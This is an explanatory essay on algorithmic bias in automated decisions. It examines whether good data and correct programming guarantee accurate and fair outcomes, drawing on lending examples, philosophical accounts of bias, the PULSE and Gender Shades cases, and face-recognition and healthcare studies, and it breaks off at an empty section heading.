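# Algorithmic bias in automated decisions: can good data and good programming guarantee accuracy and fairness?

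## The claim that a system is only as good as its data and programming

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or scores the person for someone else who decides. Lenders use such systems to approve loans, employers use them to sort job applications, and courts use them to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Algorithmic bias means systematic, unfair differences in how these systems treat people. People debating it often say that a computer system is only as accurate and unbiased as its data and programming.

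The claim is appealing because a computer carries out instructions and has no stake in who gets a loan. If a decision is wrong, it seems that somebody must have supplied a wrong figure or written a wrong instruction, and that the mistake can be corrected. Critics of automated decisions make the claim too. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2014) wrote that "an algorithm is only as good as the data it works with" in response to people who hoped that data mining would take human bias out of decisions. Data often carry the prejudices of whoever made the earlier decisions.

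An engineer can agree with all of that and still conclude that cleaning the data and checking the code will make the decisions right. This conclusion goes beyond the limit claim, which is that a system's decisions can be no better than its data and programming. It is the guarantee claim, which is that good data and correct programming are enough to make decisions accurate and fair. People have long confused the two claims.

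### From Babbage to "bias in, bias out"

Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century English mathematician who designed mechanical calculating engines, recalled in his 1864 memoir that two members of Parliament had asked him whether the right answers would come out if someone put wrong figures into the machine. He wrote that he could not grasp what confusion of ideas would lead anyone to ask. But the blog post *Pray-Mister-Babbage problems* (2018) points out that Babbage also told them his later Analytical Engine could be built to tolerate some wrong figures. If an operator stopped it at any turn of the handle and moved the figure-wheels to other digits, it would still make its next calculation correctly. He thought this property useless, since the mechanism ought to be locked under glass. The post treats it as an early hint of error-correcting codes, which add redundant digits to a message so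 that the receiver can restore garbled ones. Spell-checkers also get right answers from wrong inputs, so the parliamentarians' question was less foolish than Babbage made it sound.

"Garbage in, garbage out" came into use with electronic computers. Atlas Obscura's *Is This the First Time Anyone Printed, ‘Garbage In, Garbage Out’?* describes how a 1963 wire story was long thought to be the first printed use, while several books credited George Fuechsel, an IBM instructor who remembered coining the phrase in 1958 or 1959. The earliest known use is in a report on Army mathematicians in an Indiana newspaper, The Hammond Times, of 10 November 1957, which Word Histories' *garbage in, garbage out* reprints. In the report, Specialist William D. Mellin, a programmer, explained that if someone programs a problem sloppily the answer will be wrong, and the machine cannot correct the mistake because "It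 can't think for itself". He did not mention bad data, but by 1961 a Virginia newspaper was applying the phrase to the quality of the information fed in, which is the sense that lasted.

The 1957 report also claims that good data and good programming guarantee correct results. It describes computers that, "fed the right figures by the men who know how", produce the right answers in split seconds. W. E. Patton objected to the term "Gigo" in a letter to the Los Angeles Times in December 1961. He wrote that data-processing people had coined it to defend their position, and that a proper system ought to include controls that secure the right results.

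The version about discrimination is much newer. Mayson (2016) adapted the phrase in *Bias In, Bias Out*, a talk on algorithmic fairness. In a 2019 Yale Law Journal article of the same title, Mayson explained the older phrase as meaning that algorithmic prediction is only as good as its training data. The article goes further than its title, arguing that racial inequality in criminal risk scores comes from prediction itself rather than from the input data or the algorithm. Any forecast projects the past forward, so if Black people were arrested more often in the past, an accurate forecast of arrests will show them being arrested more often in future. If Mayson is right, a court could have faultless arrest records and faultless code and still have the disparity.

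### How a lender's model gets made

An imaginary lender can illustrate what "data" and "programming" cover. The lender wants to predict which loan applicants will fail to repay, and it has records of 10,000 past loans. Each record contains features, the facts about the applicant that a model may use: income, existing debt, years in the current job, and missed payments in the last two years. Each record also contains a label, the recorded outcome that the model is to predict, which here is whether the borrower defaulted within two years. The features and labels of the past loans together make up the training data.

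Somebody had to choose default within two years as the label. The lender can count defaults, but it may really care about profit or about keeping its customers solvent. *Introduction and Historical Development*, the opening of an online textbook on credit scoring, points out that the outcome arrives months or years after the decision, and often only for applicants whom the lender accepted. The lender could avoid the wait by using its loan officers' past approvals as the label, but the model would then imitate the officers instead of predicting repayment. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, distinguishes automation that copies human judgment from automation that looks for whatever predicts an outcome.

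Next the programmers choose a loss function, a formula that turns each error into a number. A common choice is the squared error, (r − y)², where r is the model's score for a borrower, between 0 and 1, and y is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if they repaid. Training adjusts the model until the total loss over the past cases is as small as the procedure can make it.

Suppose that 100 past borrowers had identical features and that 8 of them defaulted. Giving all of them the score r costs

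8(1 − r)² + 92r².

A score of 0 gives a total squared loss of 8, and a score of 0.5 gives 25. The lowest loss, 7.36, comes from a score of 0.08, which is the share who defaulted. In general, the best possible score under squared loss is the probability of the outcome given the features, r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x). *Classification*, another chapter of the same textbook, compares this score to a lookup table that gives the frequency of the outcome for each setting of the features. In practice the lender cannot look the answer up, because few new applicants match a hundred old ones in every feature. Much of the skill in machine learning lies in estimating scores for combinations of features that appear in few or no records.

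To turn a score into a decision, a lender needs a threshold above which it refuses the loan. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the threshold that minimises expected cost is one half, but the costs are seldom equal. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a tutorial for the widely used software library scikit-learn, works with German credit data in which accepting a bad borrower costs five times as much as turning away a good one. If the probability of default is p, lending has an expected cost of 5p and refusing has an expected cost of 1 − p, so the lender should refuse whenever p is above 1/6, or about 17%. If it judged a bad loan to be only twice as costly, the threshold would be 1/3. An applicant with a score of 25% would be refused at the first threshold and accepted at the second, even though the data and the model are the same. The US Federal Deposit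 Insurance Corporation's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007), written for its bank examiners, notes that each bank sets its cut-off scores to fit its own appetite for risk.

The lender could instead write its rules by hand, such as refusing anyone who earns less than a stated amount or who missed more than one payment last year. Managers would debate the rule and a programmer would translate it into code. The system would need no training data, only the facts about the applicant, and somebody could check the code against the written policy. Hand-written code can still fail badly. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* cites the flawed Post Office software that led British courts to convict hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud. With a learned model, however, programmers write the procedure that searches for a rule, and nobody writes the rule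 itself. The procedure can run exactly as they intended and still produce a rule that the managers would have rejected had they seen it written down.

### Why the limit does not give the guarantee

The claim that a system is only as good as its data and programming means that it needs good data and programming to make good decisions. This is different from claiming that good data and programming guarantee good decisions, and neither claim implies the other. A car needs fuel to run, for example, but having fuel doesn't guarantee that it will run.

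If the lender recorded only its applicants' heights, its decisions would be hardly better than guesswork, even if every measurement were accurate to the millimetre and the code had no bugs. This example refutes the guarantee claim but not the limit claim. A defender of the guarantee will reply, fairly, that height was never good data for the purpose. But if data count as good only when they lead to right decisions, the guarantee claim is true by definition and the lender learns nothing from it. The claim is worth testing only if someone can judge whether the data and programming are good before seeing the decisions. Good data might then mean accurate, complete, relevant records of the right people, and good programming might mean code that does what its writers intended.

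Even relevant questions with true answers can produce misleading data. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes a system that assessed ill people for a state-provided caregiver. The assessment included a field for foot problems, and an assessor entered "none" for one person because they were an amputee.

The claim that data and programming limit a system is looser than it sounds. In *From Garbage to Gold*, Lee-St. John, Lawson and Piechowski-Jozwiak (2026) sought to explain how a system at Cleveland Clinic Abu Dhabi predicted first strokes and heart attacks from several thousand error-prone features of hospital records, with no manual cleaning. Over 588,105 patients, it did markedly better than the standard risk model would have been expected to do. Their explanation distinguishes errors in the recorded features from a deeper problem, which is that even perfectly measured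 features may reveal too little about the hidden conditions that drive the outcome. Cleaning a short list of features fixes only the errors, but adding many distinct features, even error-prone ones, can overcome both problems as the number of features grows without limit.

Suppose 25 crude indicators of whether a household is short of money are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote among them is right about 98% of the time. If they all share one fault and err together, the vote is no more accurate than a single indicator. Lee-St. John and colleagues likewise find that systematic errors limit how much extra features can help, and they still see a role for cleaning the labels.

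"Bias in, bias out" has exceptions. Suppose the lender's officers disliked one group and approved its members only when something outside the records, such as a convincing interview, made them look unusually safe. The lender learns about repayment only from the loans it granted, so its records for that group consist largely of people who were safer than their income and debts suggest. A model trained on those records will score the group's later applicants as safer than they are. Rambachan and Roth (2019) prove in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that in such a setting, the more biased the human decision-makers were against a group, the more the model favours it, an effect they call bias reversal.

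The result depends on how the lender builds the training data. If the lender trains the model on the officers' approvals, or records everyone they refused as a defaulter, the model inherits the officers' bias. Rambachan and Roth also assume that the records measure repayment without bias, which is doubtful in many settings.

In both results, the system still depends on its inputs. The hospital's extra features supplied information that the errors had obscured, and the officers' prejudice still distorts the lender's scores, though not in the direction the slogan would lead people to expect. The part of the limit claim that survives is close to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory under which no calculation on a set of features can yield more information about the outcome than the features contain. The theorem sets an upper limit but does not establish how close any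 real system comes to it.

### The four premises of the guarantee claim

The guarantee claim needs several things to be true at once:

1. The program, its data and the case at hand fix the output.
2. Good data and correct code give accurate decisions.
3. Unbiased data and neutral code give fair decisions.
4. People can check that the data and the code are good.

The "only" in "only as good as" depends on the premise that program, data and case together determine the output. Mellin's remark that the machine cannot think for itself is an early version of this premise. If anything else affected the result, the lender could perfect its records and code and still not control part of the decision. It also matters whether "output" means the score on a screen or the decision of a clerk who reads the score and may overrule it.

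Accuracy and fairness need separate premises, because a lender might achieve one without the other. The accuracy premise is the reason to expect that spending money on cleaner records and code reviews will lead to fewer bad loans and mistaken refusals. It has to hold for new applicants, about whom the lender knows only the features, as well as for the past borrowers in the training data.

The fairness premise matters more to the people whom a system scores. An organisation that relies on it can answer a complaint of discrimination by opening its data and code to inspection, and if the premise is sound, that should settle the complaint. *A survey on bias in machine learning research* (2023) reports that some researchers expect an adequate choice of model or training procedure to eliminate biased predictions, but warns that predictions can be biased even when the data are not. Whether the premise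 is sound depends largely on what "unbiased", "neutral" and "fair" mean, and people use all three words in more than one sense.

A guarantee based on good data and correct code is useful only to someone who can check that the data and code meet those conditions. They might ensure good decisions every time, but a refused applicant would still have no reason to trust the lender if nobody could tell good data from bad. Patton asked for something similar in 1961 when he demanded controls. The applicant's position has also changed since then. Someone sitting across from a loan officer can point out a mistake in the credit file, but *When is automated decision making legitimate?* observes that someone applying through an automated process might have no equivalent chance.

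## What it means to call a system biased

The fairness premise, that unbiased data and neutral code give fair decisions, is ambiguous because "biased" has more than one meaning. A statistician and a refused loan applicant can both call a lender's data biased and mean different things.

In statistics, bias is error that leans consistently in one direction. If θ is the true value of some quantity and θ̂ is an estimate of it, the bias of the estimate is

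E[θ̂] − θ,

which is the average of the estimate over many repetitions, minus the truth. The philosopher Catherine Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, imagines researchers who pin the sign-up sheet for a survey near the top of a noticeboard. Tall people are more likely to sign up, so the survey overstates average height however often the researchers repeat it. The survey is biased, but it wrongs nobody.

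Morally objectionable bias is a systematic and unfair disadvantage to some people, and a system can have it even when its estimates are exactly right. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, discuss a university that predicts which students will succeed. Suppose racism at the university holds minority students back, so that 60% of them graduate, compared with 80% of equally well-prepared classmates. A model that predicts these rates has no statistical bias. But if the university admits only applicants with a predicted chance of at least 70%, it will turn minority applicants away because of how it treated earlier ones. If it instead used the predictions to decide who gets extra tutoring, the help would go to the students whom racism holds back. For this reason, Fazelpour and Danks hold that bias depends on more than the code, and that the same code could be biased at one university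 and unbiased at another.

### Departures from a norm

In *Bias* (2022), the philosopher Thomas Kelly tries to cover both the pejorative and non-pejorative uses of "biased" with one account. He says bias involves "a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness". A biased coin departs from the standard set by fair coins, and a biased referee departs from a norm of impartiality. Kelly thinks that calling them biased criticizes only the referee. In *Comments on Kelly*, Berker (2025) argues against giving the word a separate, non-pejorative sense.

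If Kelly is right, "unbiased" is an incomplete description until somebody names the norm, so a lender that calls its data unbiased tells applicants very little unless it also says which norm it used. The university's model is unbiased by the norm that predictions should match the graduation record, but its admissions policy is biased by the norm that applicants shouldn't be disadvantaged by the university's mistreatment of other people. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, points out that Kelly's account explains why arguments about bias are so hard to settle, because the two sides often disagree about which norms are genuine, and people who check themselves against their own norms tend to find that they are unbiased.

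Kelly also distinguishes a biased process from a biased outcome. A review of the book in Public Discourse (2023) gives the example of a pollster who surveys a single city without knowing that it perfectly represents the whole country. The method is biased, but the result isn't. An unbiased process can also produce a biased outcome, so the quality of what goes into a system doesn't guarantee that the outcome will be fair.

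Kelly's account may be too broad. Johnson mentions a speaker who always pronounces "Gödel" as "girdle", which is a systematic departure from a norm but hardly a bias. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a basketball referee who makes the same wrong call equally often against both teams and seems incompetent rather than biased. Kelly replies that he is sharpening the everyday concept for theoretical use, and that a sharpened concept may differ from ordinary usage at the margins. The reviewer thinks the difference is too large to count as marginal. Similarly, a lending model that overstates every applicant's risk by ten percentage points is statistically biased, but it needn't favour one group over another.

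Johnson argues instead that a bias is whatever lets a mind or machine choose between conclusions that fit the evidence equally well. For example, the human visual system assumes that light comes from above, which lets it interpret shading as depth. Machine learning has had a similar idea, called inductive bias, since Tom Mitchell's work in 1980. An inductive bias is an assumption that a learning procedure uses to generalize from past cases to new ones. If a lender has records of borrowers who earned $30,000 and $32,000 but none who earned $31,000, it can score an applicant who earns $31,000 only by making an assumption, such as that people with similar incomes carry similar risks.

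Kelly replied in *In Defense of Bias* (2025) that many standard cases of bias are not best understood as choices between conclusions that the evidence leaves open. On either view, "unbiased programming" can't mean programming without assumptions, because a learning procedure needs assumptions to make any predictions about new applicants.

### Three kinds of bias in a pothole app

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum proposed a narrower definition for computing in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996). They set the statistical sense aside and used "bias" to mean unfair discrimination. A system discriminates unfairly, on their definition, if it denies people a good or an opportunity, or gives them a bad outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. They then divided bias by its source:

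- Preexisting bias is present in society, or in the designers, before anyone builds the system.
- Technical bias comes from the workings of the system, such as a screen too small to show every option, or a formula that captures a vague concept badly.
- Emergent bias appears once people use the system, often because they have different abilities, needs or values from the ones the designers expected. Written instructions for people who can't read are an example.

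Stinson tests this division on Street Bump, a smartphone app that detects bumps during car rides and reports their location to a central system for allocating road repairs. The app was supposed to make repairs fairer. Kate Crawford pointed out in 2013 that smartphones were much more common in wealthier neighbourhoods, so those neighbourhoods would report more of their potholes. The bias looks preexisting, because the wealth inequality existed before the app. It also looks technical, because the app works only on certain phones, and emergent, because the designers expected a kind of user that many neighbourhoods lacked. Stinson finds it hard to say which label is right.

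The three labels overlap because they describe different aspects of a bias, namely how old the inequality is, which part of the system passes it on, and when the mismatch shows up. A city could still use all three as prompts to send inspectors to streets with few reports, take reports by telephone, and check after the launch where reports were coming from. Checking the reports for errors would not help, because the fault in the data is the potholes that nobody reported, and every report the city did receive might describe a real one.

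### The argument over PULSE

In June 2020 two well-known researchers argued in public about where bias comes from. A team at Duke University had released the system described in *PULSE* (2020), which generates a sharp face to match a low-resolution picture of one. A Twitter user gave it a pixelated picture of Barack Obama, and it produced a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, commented that "ML [machine learning] systems are biased when data is biased". He explained that the network had learned from photographs of mainly white people. If trained on pictures from Senegal, he wrote, the exact same system would make everyone look African.

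LeCun argued from a thought experiment in which the program stays fixed, the data change, and the bias changes with them. In later posts, which The Gradient collected, he listed other causes of bias, including the features, the model's architecture, the objective it optimises and how people deploy it, but he thought data had become the main cause. Engineers who designed features by hand built their own assumptions into them, whereas newer networks learn their features from raw inputs such as pixels. LeCun thought that choosing one general-purpose network over another wouldn't tilt a system towards any kind of person. He suggested showing the network each category of example equally often during training.

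Some evidence supports LeCun's view. The Batch's *Bias in Plain Sight, Apple's New AI, Amazon's Virtual Fitting Room* reported that PULSE's developers also blamed racially imbalanced data. VentureBeat reported that an analysis of part of the photograph collection had found far more white men and women than Black women.

The researcher El Mahdi El Mhamdi argued that even if the system learned from the whole American population, changing the loss function would affect how many faces came out white. If changing either the data or the code can change the result, neither is the only cause. Alex Rubinsteyn, another researcher, added that showing the network each category equally often is itself a choice about the algorithm.

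Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, told LeCun, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." LeCun was explaining one system's error, while Gebru was talking about harm, which a system can cause without making that kind of error. In a conference tutorial quoted by VentureBeat, Gebru said that "fairness is not just about data sets, and it's not just about math", and asked computer vision researchers to consider how widely people use the technology to marginalise others. A face recogniser that worked equally well on every face could still help police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others. In *Beyond Fairness in Computer Vision*, Gebru (2024) later called fairness a useful lens that reveals only a narrow segment of the harms.

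The two positions are closer than the quarrel suggested. LeCun conceded within a day or so that bias has several causes, and The Daily Pennsylvanian (2025) later reported him emphasising that nobody can eliminate bias from an AI system. The two sides still disagreed about whether fixing the data should come first.

### Surnames from X to Z

Stinson argues that "algorithm" has several meanings, in reply to the many people who think algorithms can't be biased because they are mathematics. Nobody thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 is biased, but hardly anyone denies that a whole hiring system, including its staff and its purposes, can be. In computer science the word usually means something in between, a set of rules for carrying out a specific task, and the same rules can be harmless in one task but discriminatory in another.

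Stinson's example is alphabetical order, which Toronto-area school boards used in the 2020–21 school year to assign children who were learning online to virtual classrooms. The boards were slow to hire enough teachers, and the classes at the end of the alphabet were left without them. Pupils whose surnames began with Z waited an extra two weeks for their classes to start, and the overwhelming majority of them were Chinese-Canadian. Stinson calculated from the 2000 US census that 6.8% of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people.

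Better data wouldn't have helped, because the bias would have remained even if the boards had spelled every name correctly and put every child in the right alphabetical place. The rule didn't mention race, but the first letter of a surname acted as a proxy for it.

The shortage of teachers meant that some pupils would have to wait, but alphabetical order determined which ones. A lottery would have spread the delay across the alphabet. Stinson also recalls supervising a university mathematics exam in a hall for the last part of the alphabet, where all but one of about 80 students with surnames beginning with Z were Asian. The hall had the same lighting, desks and spare paper as the others, so the sorting did them no harm. Alphabetical order became discriminatory in Toronto because it was used to ration something scarce.

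LeCun could accept all of this, since his list of causes included deployment and he was writing about systems that learn. Stinson has a second example that fits such systems better. K-means, a standard procedure, sorts data points into a chosen number of clusters and places the cluster centres to minimise the total distance from the points to their centres. If the data contain a large, spread-out group and a small group some way off, k-means with two centres puts both inside the large group, because that reduces the total most, and leaves the small group far from either. Ghadiri, Samadi and Vempala showed in 2021 that a simple change to the objective gives each group its own centre. The data are artificial and the same under both objectives, so prejudice in the records cannot explain the difference.

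Fazelpour and Danks argue that developers optimise an algorithm for some measure of success, and that choosing the measure builds in a judgement about what matters. They are replying to people who compare an algorithm to a hammer, which isn't biased itself even if someone uses it in a biased way. In the example, minimising total distance gives a small group little influence over where the centres go, although counting every point equally sounds neutral.

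### Where a bias is and who is responsible for it

Stinson treats where a bias enters and who is responsible for it as separate questions. A bias can enter when people choose the problem, collect the data, design the algorithm, build the model or use the result. For instance, Stinson traces the bias in the UK's 2020 exam grades to the model rather than to the schools' past results. To assess blame, Stinson borrows a distinction from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Reckless people knowingly create an unreasonable risk, and negligent people overlook a risk they ought to have noticed. Politicians who redraw electoral districts to weaken certain voters' influence act on purpose. The Toronto school boards are a harder case, because it isn't clear that they should have foreseen the delay.

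PULSE shows that the source of a bias and the responsibility for it can lie with different people. Its developers, a team at Duke, used an existing face generator, StyleGAN, which had been trained on photographs collected by researchers at Nvidia. Nvidia's collection was skewed, but the Duke team chose to build on it. They also tested their system on a standard set of celebrity photographs that was almost 90% white, and they later warned that bias might go unnoticed across the field because this was the accepted benchmark.

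During the 2020 argument, the computer scientist Charles Isbell objected that blaming the data shifts responsibility away from the people who design algorithms. With Stinson's distinction, we can agree with LeCun about where PULSE's bias was without excusing anyone. People can also avoid responsibility by blaming the algorithm. When Stanford Hospital left junior doctors who worked directly with Covid-19 patients out of its first round of vaccinations, its trustees blamed "the algorithm", though people had chosen the rules and decided to follow them.

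### Wrongs other than bias

Some critics think the search for bias has pushed other moral questions aside. In *Bias in the Machine?*, Arriagada-Bruneau (2026) objects to treating bias as a separate flaw that engineers can find and remove, and to presuming that the system is then fair. On this view, bias comes from the institutions around a system as well as from its data and code, so organisations should expect to manage it for as long as they use the system. Arriagada-Bruneau also argues that statistical measures of bias don't show whether people had a say in the decision or whether the institution treated them with respect.

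A system can also treat everyone equally badly. The reviewer of Kelly's book recalls a football player's remark that the coach Vince Lombardi treated all his players the same, "like dogs". A lender that hid the same unfair fee in every contract would wrong its customers without favouring any of them. With some systems, the main objection is to using them at all. Partnership on AI gives the example of scores that help courts decide whether to hold a defendant before trial, because using them could amount to punishing people for attributes outside their control. Making the scores equally accurate for every group wouldn't meet that objection.

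Arriagada-Bruneau accepts that technical corrections remain essential for dealing with concrete harms, and the narrower focus has other merits. In the claim that bias can't be eliminated, "bias" means everything that ties a system to an unequal society. Even if that claim is true, a lender may still be able to close a particular gap, such as a difference in how often it refuses equally reliable borrowers from two groups. If the lender can measure that gap, it can start to reduce it without waiting for wages or housing to become fairer. A narrow definition also lets critics say that a system is unbiased but still shouldn't be used.

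## How bias enters through data

In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, Suresh and Guttag (2021) imagine two colleagues who each try to fix a model by collecting more data. A medical researcher has a model that detects heart attacks but misses more of them in women than in men. She retrains it with additional records of women who had heart attacks, and its performance for women improves. Her co-worker has a model that selects lab technicians from their CVs but seldom picks women. He adds many more women to the training data, but the model's choices don't change. More data helped the first model because its original training data included too few women. The hiring model, however, was trained on ratings that people had given each candidate. If the raters marked women down, adding more women only added more unfair ratings.

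The term "biased data" covers several different problems. Records can leave people out, measure the wrong outcome, lack an outcome altogether, or mainly reflect where people looked. Even complete and correct records can describe a society that treated some people unjustly. Collecting more data of the same kind helps when people are missing from the records, but does little to fix the other problems.

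### Too few examples of some people

Training minimises total error, so a group that supplies few of the past cases has little influence on the result. Suppose a program that guesses people's sex from photographs can learn either of two rules. The first is wrong for 2% of lighter-skinned people and 30% of darker-skinned people, and the second is wrong for 4% of both groups. If the training data contains 950 lighter-skinned faces and 50 darker-skinned ones, the first rule makes 34 errors (19 + 15) and the second makes 40, so training selects the first. With 500 faces of each kind, the first rule makes 160 errors and the second still makes 40, so the same code selects the second.

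Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, found errors of roughly this shape in commercial products. In the spring of 2017 they tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a face as male or female. In two existing sets of test photographs, about 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin, so Buolamwini and Gebru put together a more balanced set. They used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type. The error rates were:

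| Program | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A customer who saw only the first column might have thought Microsoft's program was ready for use. The African portraits were generally lower in quality than the European ones, which could have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, where the pictures were good and skin types varied most. All of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women. The audit couldn't prove that under-representation was the cause, because the companies had not disclosed their training data. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that darker skin might be correlated with face shapes or gender presentations that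 the training photographs lacked.

By August 2018 all three companies had released new versions. On the same portraits, which the companies hadn't seen, the error rate for darker women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap in error rates between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 20.8 points to 1.5 for Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. The error rate for lighter men did not rise. Programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker women, respectively.

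Better data probably account for much, but not all, of the improvement in how Microsoft's facial recognition identifies gender across skin tones. Biometric Update's *Microsoft retrains facial recognition AI to better recognize gender across skin tones* reports that the company expanded its training data, set out to collect more varied faces, and also improved the classifier. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each change contributed.

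Face recognition, which is used to check whether two photographs show the same person, has had similar problems. In 2019 NIST, the US government's measurement institute, found that algorithms wrongly matched photographs of different people 10 to more than 100 times as often in some groups as in others, depending on the algorithm. Many algorithms did badly on East Asian faces, but some developed in China did well on them. This is good evidence that the differences come from training data, since developers in China presumably had more East Asian faces to train on.

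NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists under-representation in training data as one possible reason face recognition produces more false matches for some groups than others. Missed matches depend more on photography, for instance when dark skin is underexposed or nobody adjusts the camera for a very tall traveller.

Face recognition algorithms still falsely match people from some groups more often than others. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk by a NIST scientist, gave results for one algorithm using the same match threshold for every country. Among men aged 20 to 35, it falsely matched two men born in Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons, and two men born in Ghana about once in 1,550. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reported that the leaders had changed in September's results but the gaps between groups remained.

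A false match can lead to an arrest. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026. In one case, police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, even though surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the Cognitec software that police use to search their national database (*Facial Recognition Technologies*, 2025). It ran photographs of 401 volunteers against about 180,000 custody pictures, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people. When the volunteer was not in the database and the match threshold was 0.8, the software returned a false match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. For Black women,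 the figure was 9.9%. At a threshold of 0.9, the software made no false matches but missed about 8% of true ones.

The laboratory then ran the same photographs through the intended replacement. In *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), it reported no errors of either kind, for any group, across a wide range of thresholds. Gaps reappeared outside that range, and at one very strict setting the software recognised 95.3% of Black men but 90.2% of Black women. The test photographs were also mostly clear, unlike many stills from street cameras.

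The Home Office announced in its *Summary* (2025) that it had bought the new algorithm. It also said that trained staff check every candidate the old one proposes in about 25,000 searches a month. People may not choose a fairer setting even when they have one. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had successfully pressed to keep the biased system, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer suspects.

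Face matching offers the strongest support for the claim that good data and good programming can guarantee accuracy and fairness. More varied faces in the data very likely reduced the errors, and one system got every answer right on a demanding test. Two photographs either show the same person or they don't, so someone who collects more faces can label them correctly.

Even representative data may include too few people from a small group. In an example from Suresh and Guttag, if pregnant people make up 5% of adults aged 18 to 40, they would also make up only 5% of a perfectly representative sample, and a medical model trained on it might still serve them poorly. Buolamwini and Gebru needed a balanced set of faces rather than one that matched any country's population.

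### The wrong label

Many American hospitals offer extra nursing and easier appointments to patients with complicated illnesses, and use commercial software to choose the patients. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used program. They obtained the program's scores and the medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. The program did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, and the hospital automatically put forward anyone in the top 3% of scores for the extra care.

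Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of Black and white patients who had the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. If equally sick patients had received equal scores, the Black share of those selected would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%. Wang, Landers and colleagues (2022) write in *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* that the unequal scoring cut the number of Black patients picked for extra care by more than half.

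The program predicted costs well, as its developers had intended. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so its predictions were not biased against either group. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because they received less care. As a result, the program underestimated how much help Black patients needed, even though the bills it was trained on were accurate.

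To check whether the label was at fault, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same features with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% of patients ranked by a model that predicted costs, and 26.7% of the top 3% ranked by one that predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on data from about 3.7 million patients. When the model predicted a mixture of cost and health, the excess illness among Black patients compared with white patients who had the same scores fell by 84%.

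Costs were bad data for choosing who needed care, as a defender of the guarantee claim could point out, but checking the bills would not have revealed this. The researchers found the problem by comparing costs with a separate measure, the patients' actual health, and many organisations have no such measure. Wang and colleagues had a similar worry about four common models that predict whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Whether patients return depends on their insurance, local services and willingness to seek care, as well as on how ill they are. Wang and colleagues identified this risk from the models' design and did not measure how large its effect was.

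### Outcomes that nobody saw

Obermeyer and colleagues could look up the illnesses that the cost figures did not reflect, but a lender can't find out whether the people it refused would have repaid, because they never had the loan.

Suppose 1,000 past applicants each had one missed payment. The loan officers interviewed them all and lent to the 400 who made the best impression, and 40 of those defaulted. The lender's records therefore show a 10% default rate for people with one missed payment. But suppose 120 of the 600 rejected applicants would also have defaulted. The rate for the whole group would then be 160 in 1,000, or 16%, and a model based on the lender's records would underestimate the risk of new applicants with one missed payment.

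The lender wants to know P(default | features), but from its records it can estimate only P(default | features, loan granted). The two are equal if, among people with the same features, the officers' decisions were unrelated to who would repay. The lender can't check this from its own files, because they don't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Rambachan and Roth's bias reversal, in which officers' prejudice makes the group they disliked look more creditworthy, comes from the same difference between the two probabilities.

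The gap can also preserve a mistaken belief. If the officers think that recent immigrants are bad risks and refuse them all, the lender might have 10,000 flawless records and none from a recent immigrant. A model then has to estimate their risk from data on people unlike them. If it scores them badly, the lender refuses them again, and next year's records still won't show whether they would repay.

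People in this position may also have little credit history. Wang and colleagues report that this kind of missing data makes predictions less precise for minority groups, who are then less likely to get mortgages. Someone who can't get a loan also loses the chance to build a repayment history.

Other organisations also train models on data only from people who had already been picked out for checking. Suresh and Guttag mention models of infectious disease whose only data come from people who seemed ill enough to test, and Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model learned from people officials had already chosen to investigate.

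Lenders sometimes estimate what refused applicants would have done from how similar borrowers behaved, but this assumes that the two groups are alike, which is uncertain. The reliable remedy is to lend to a random sample of the people the model would refuse. In the example, lending to 100 of the 600 refused applicants would give a usable estimate of the risk, but the lender would have to pay for about 20 defaults.

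### Patrols that follow recorded crime

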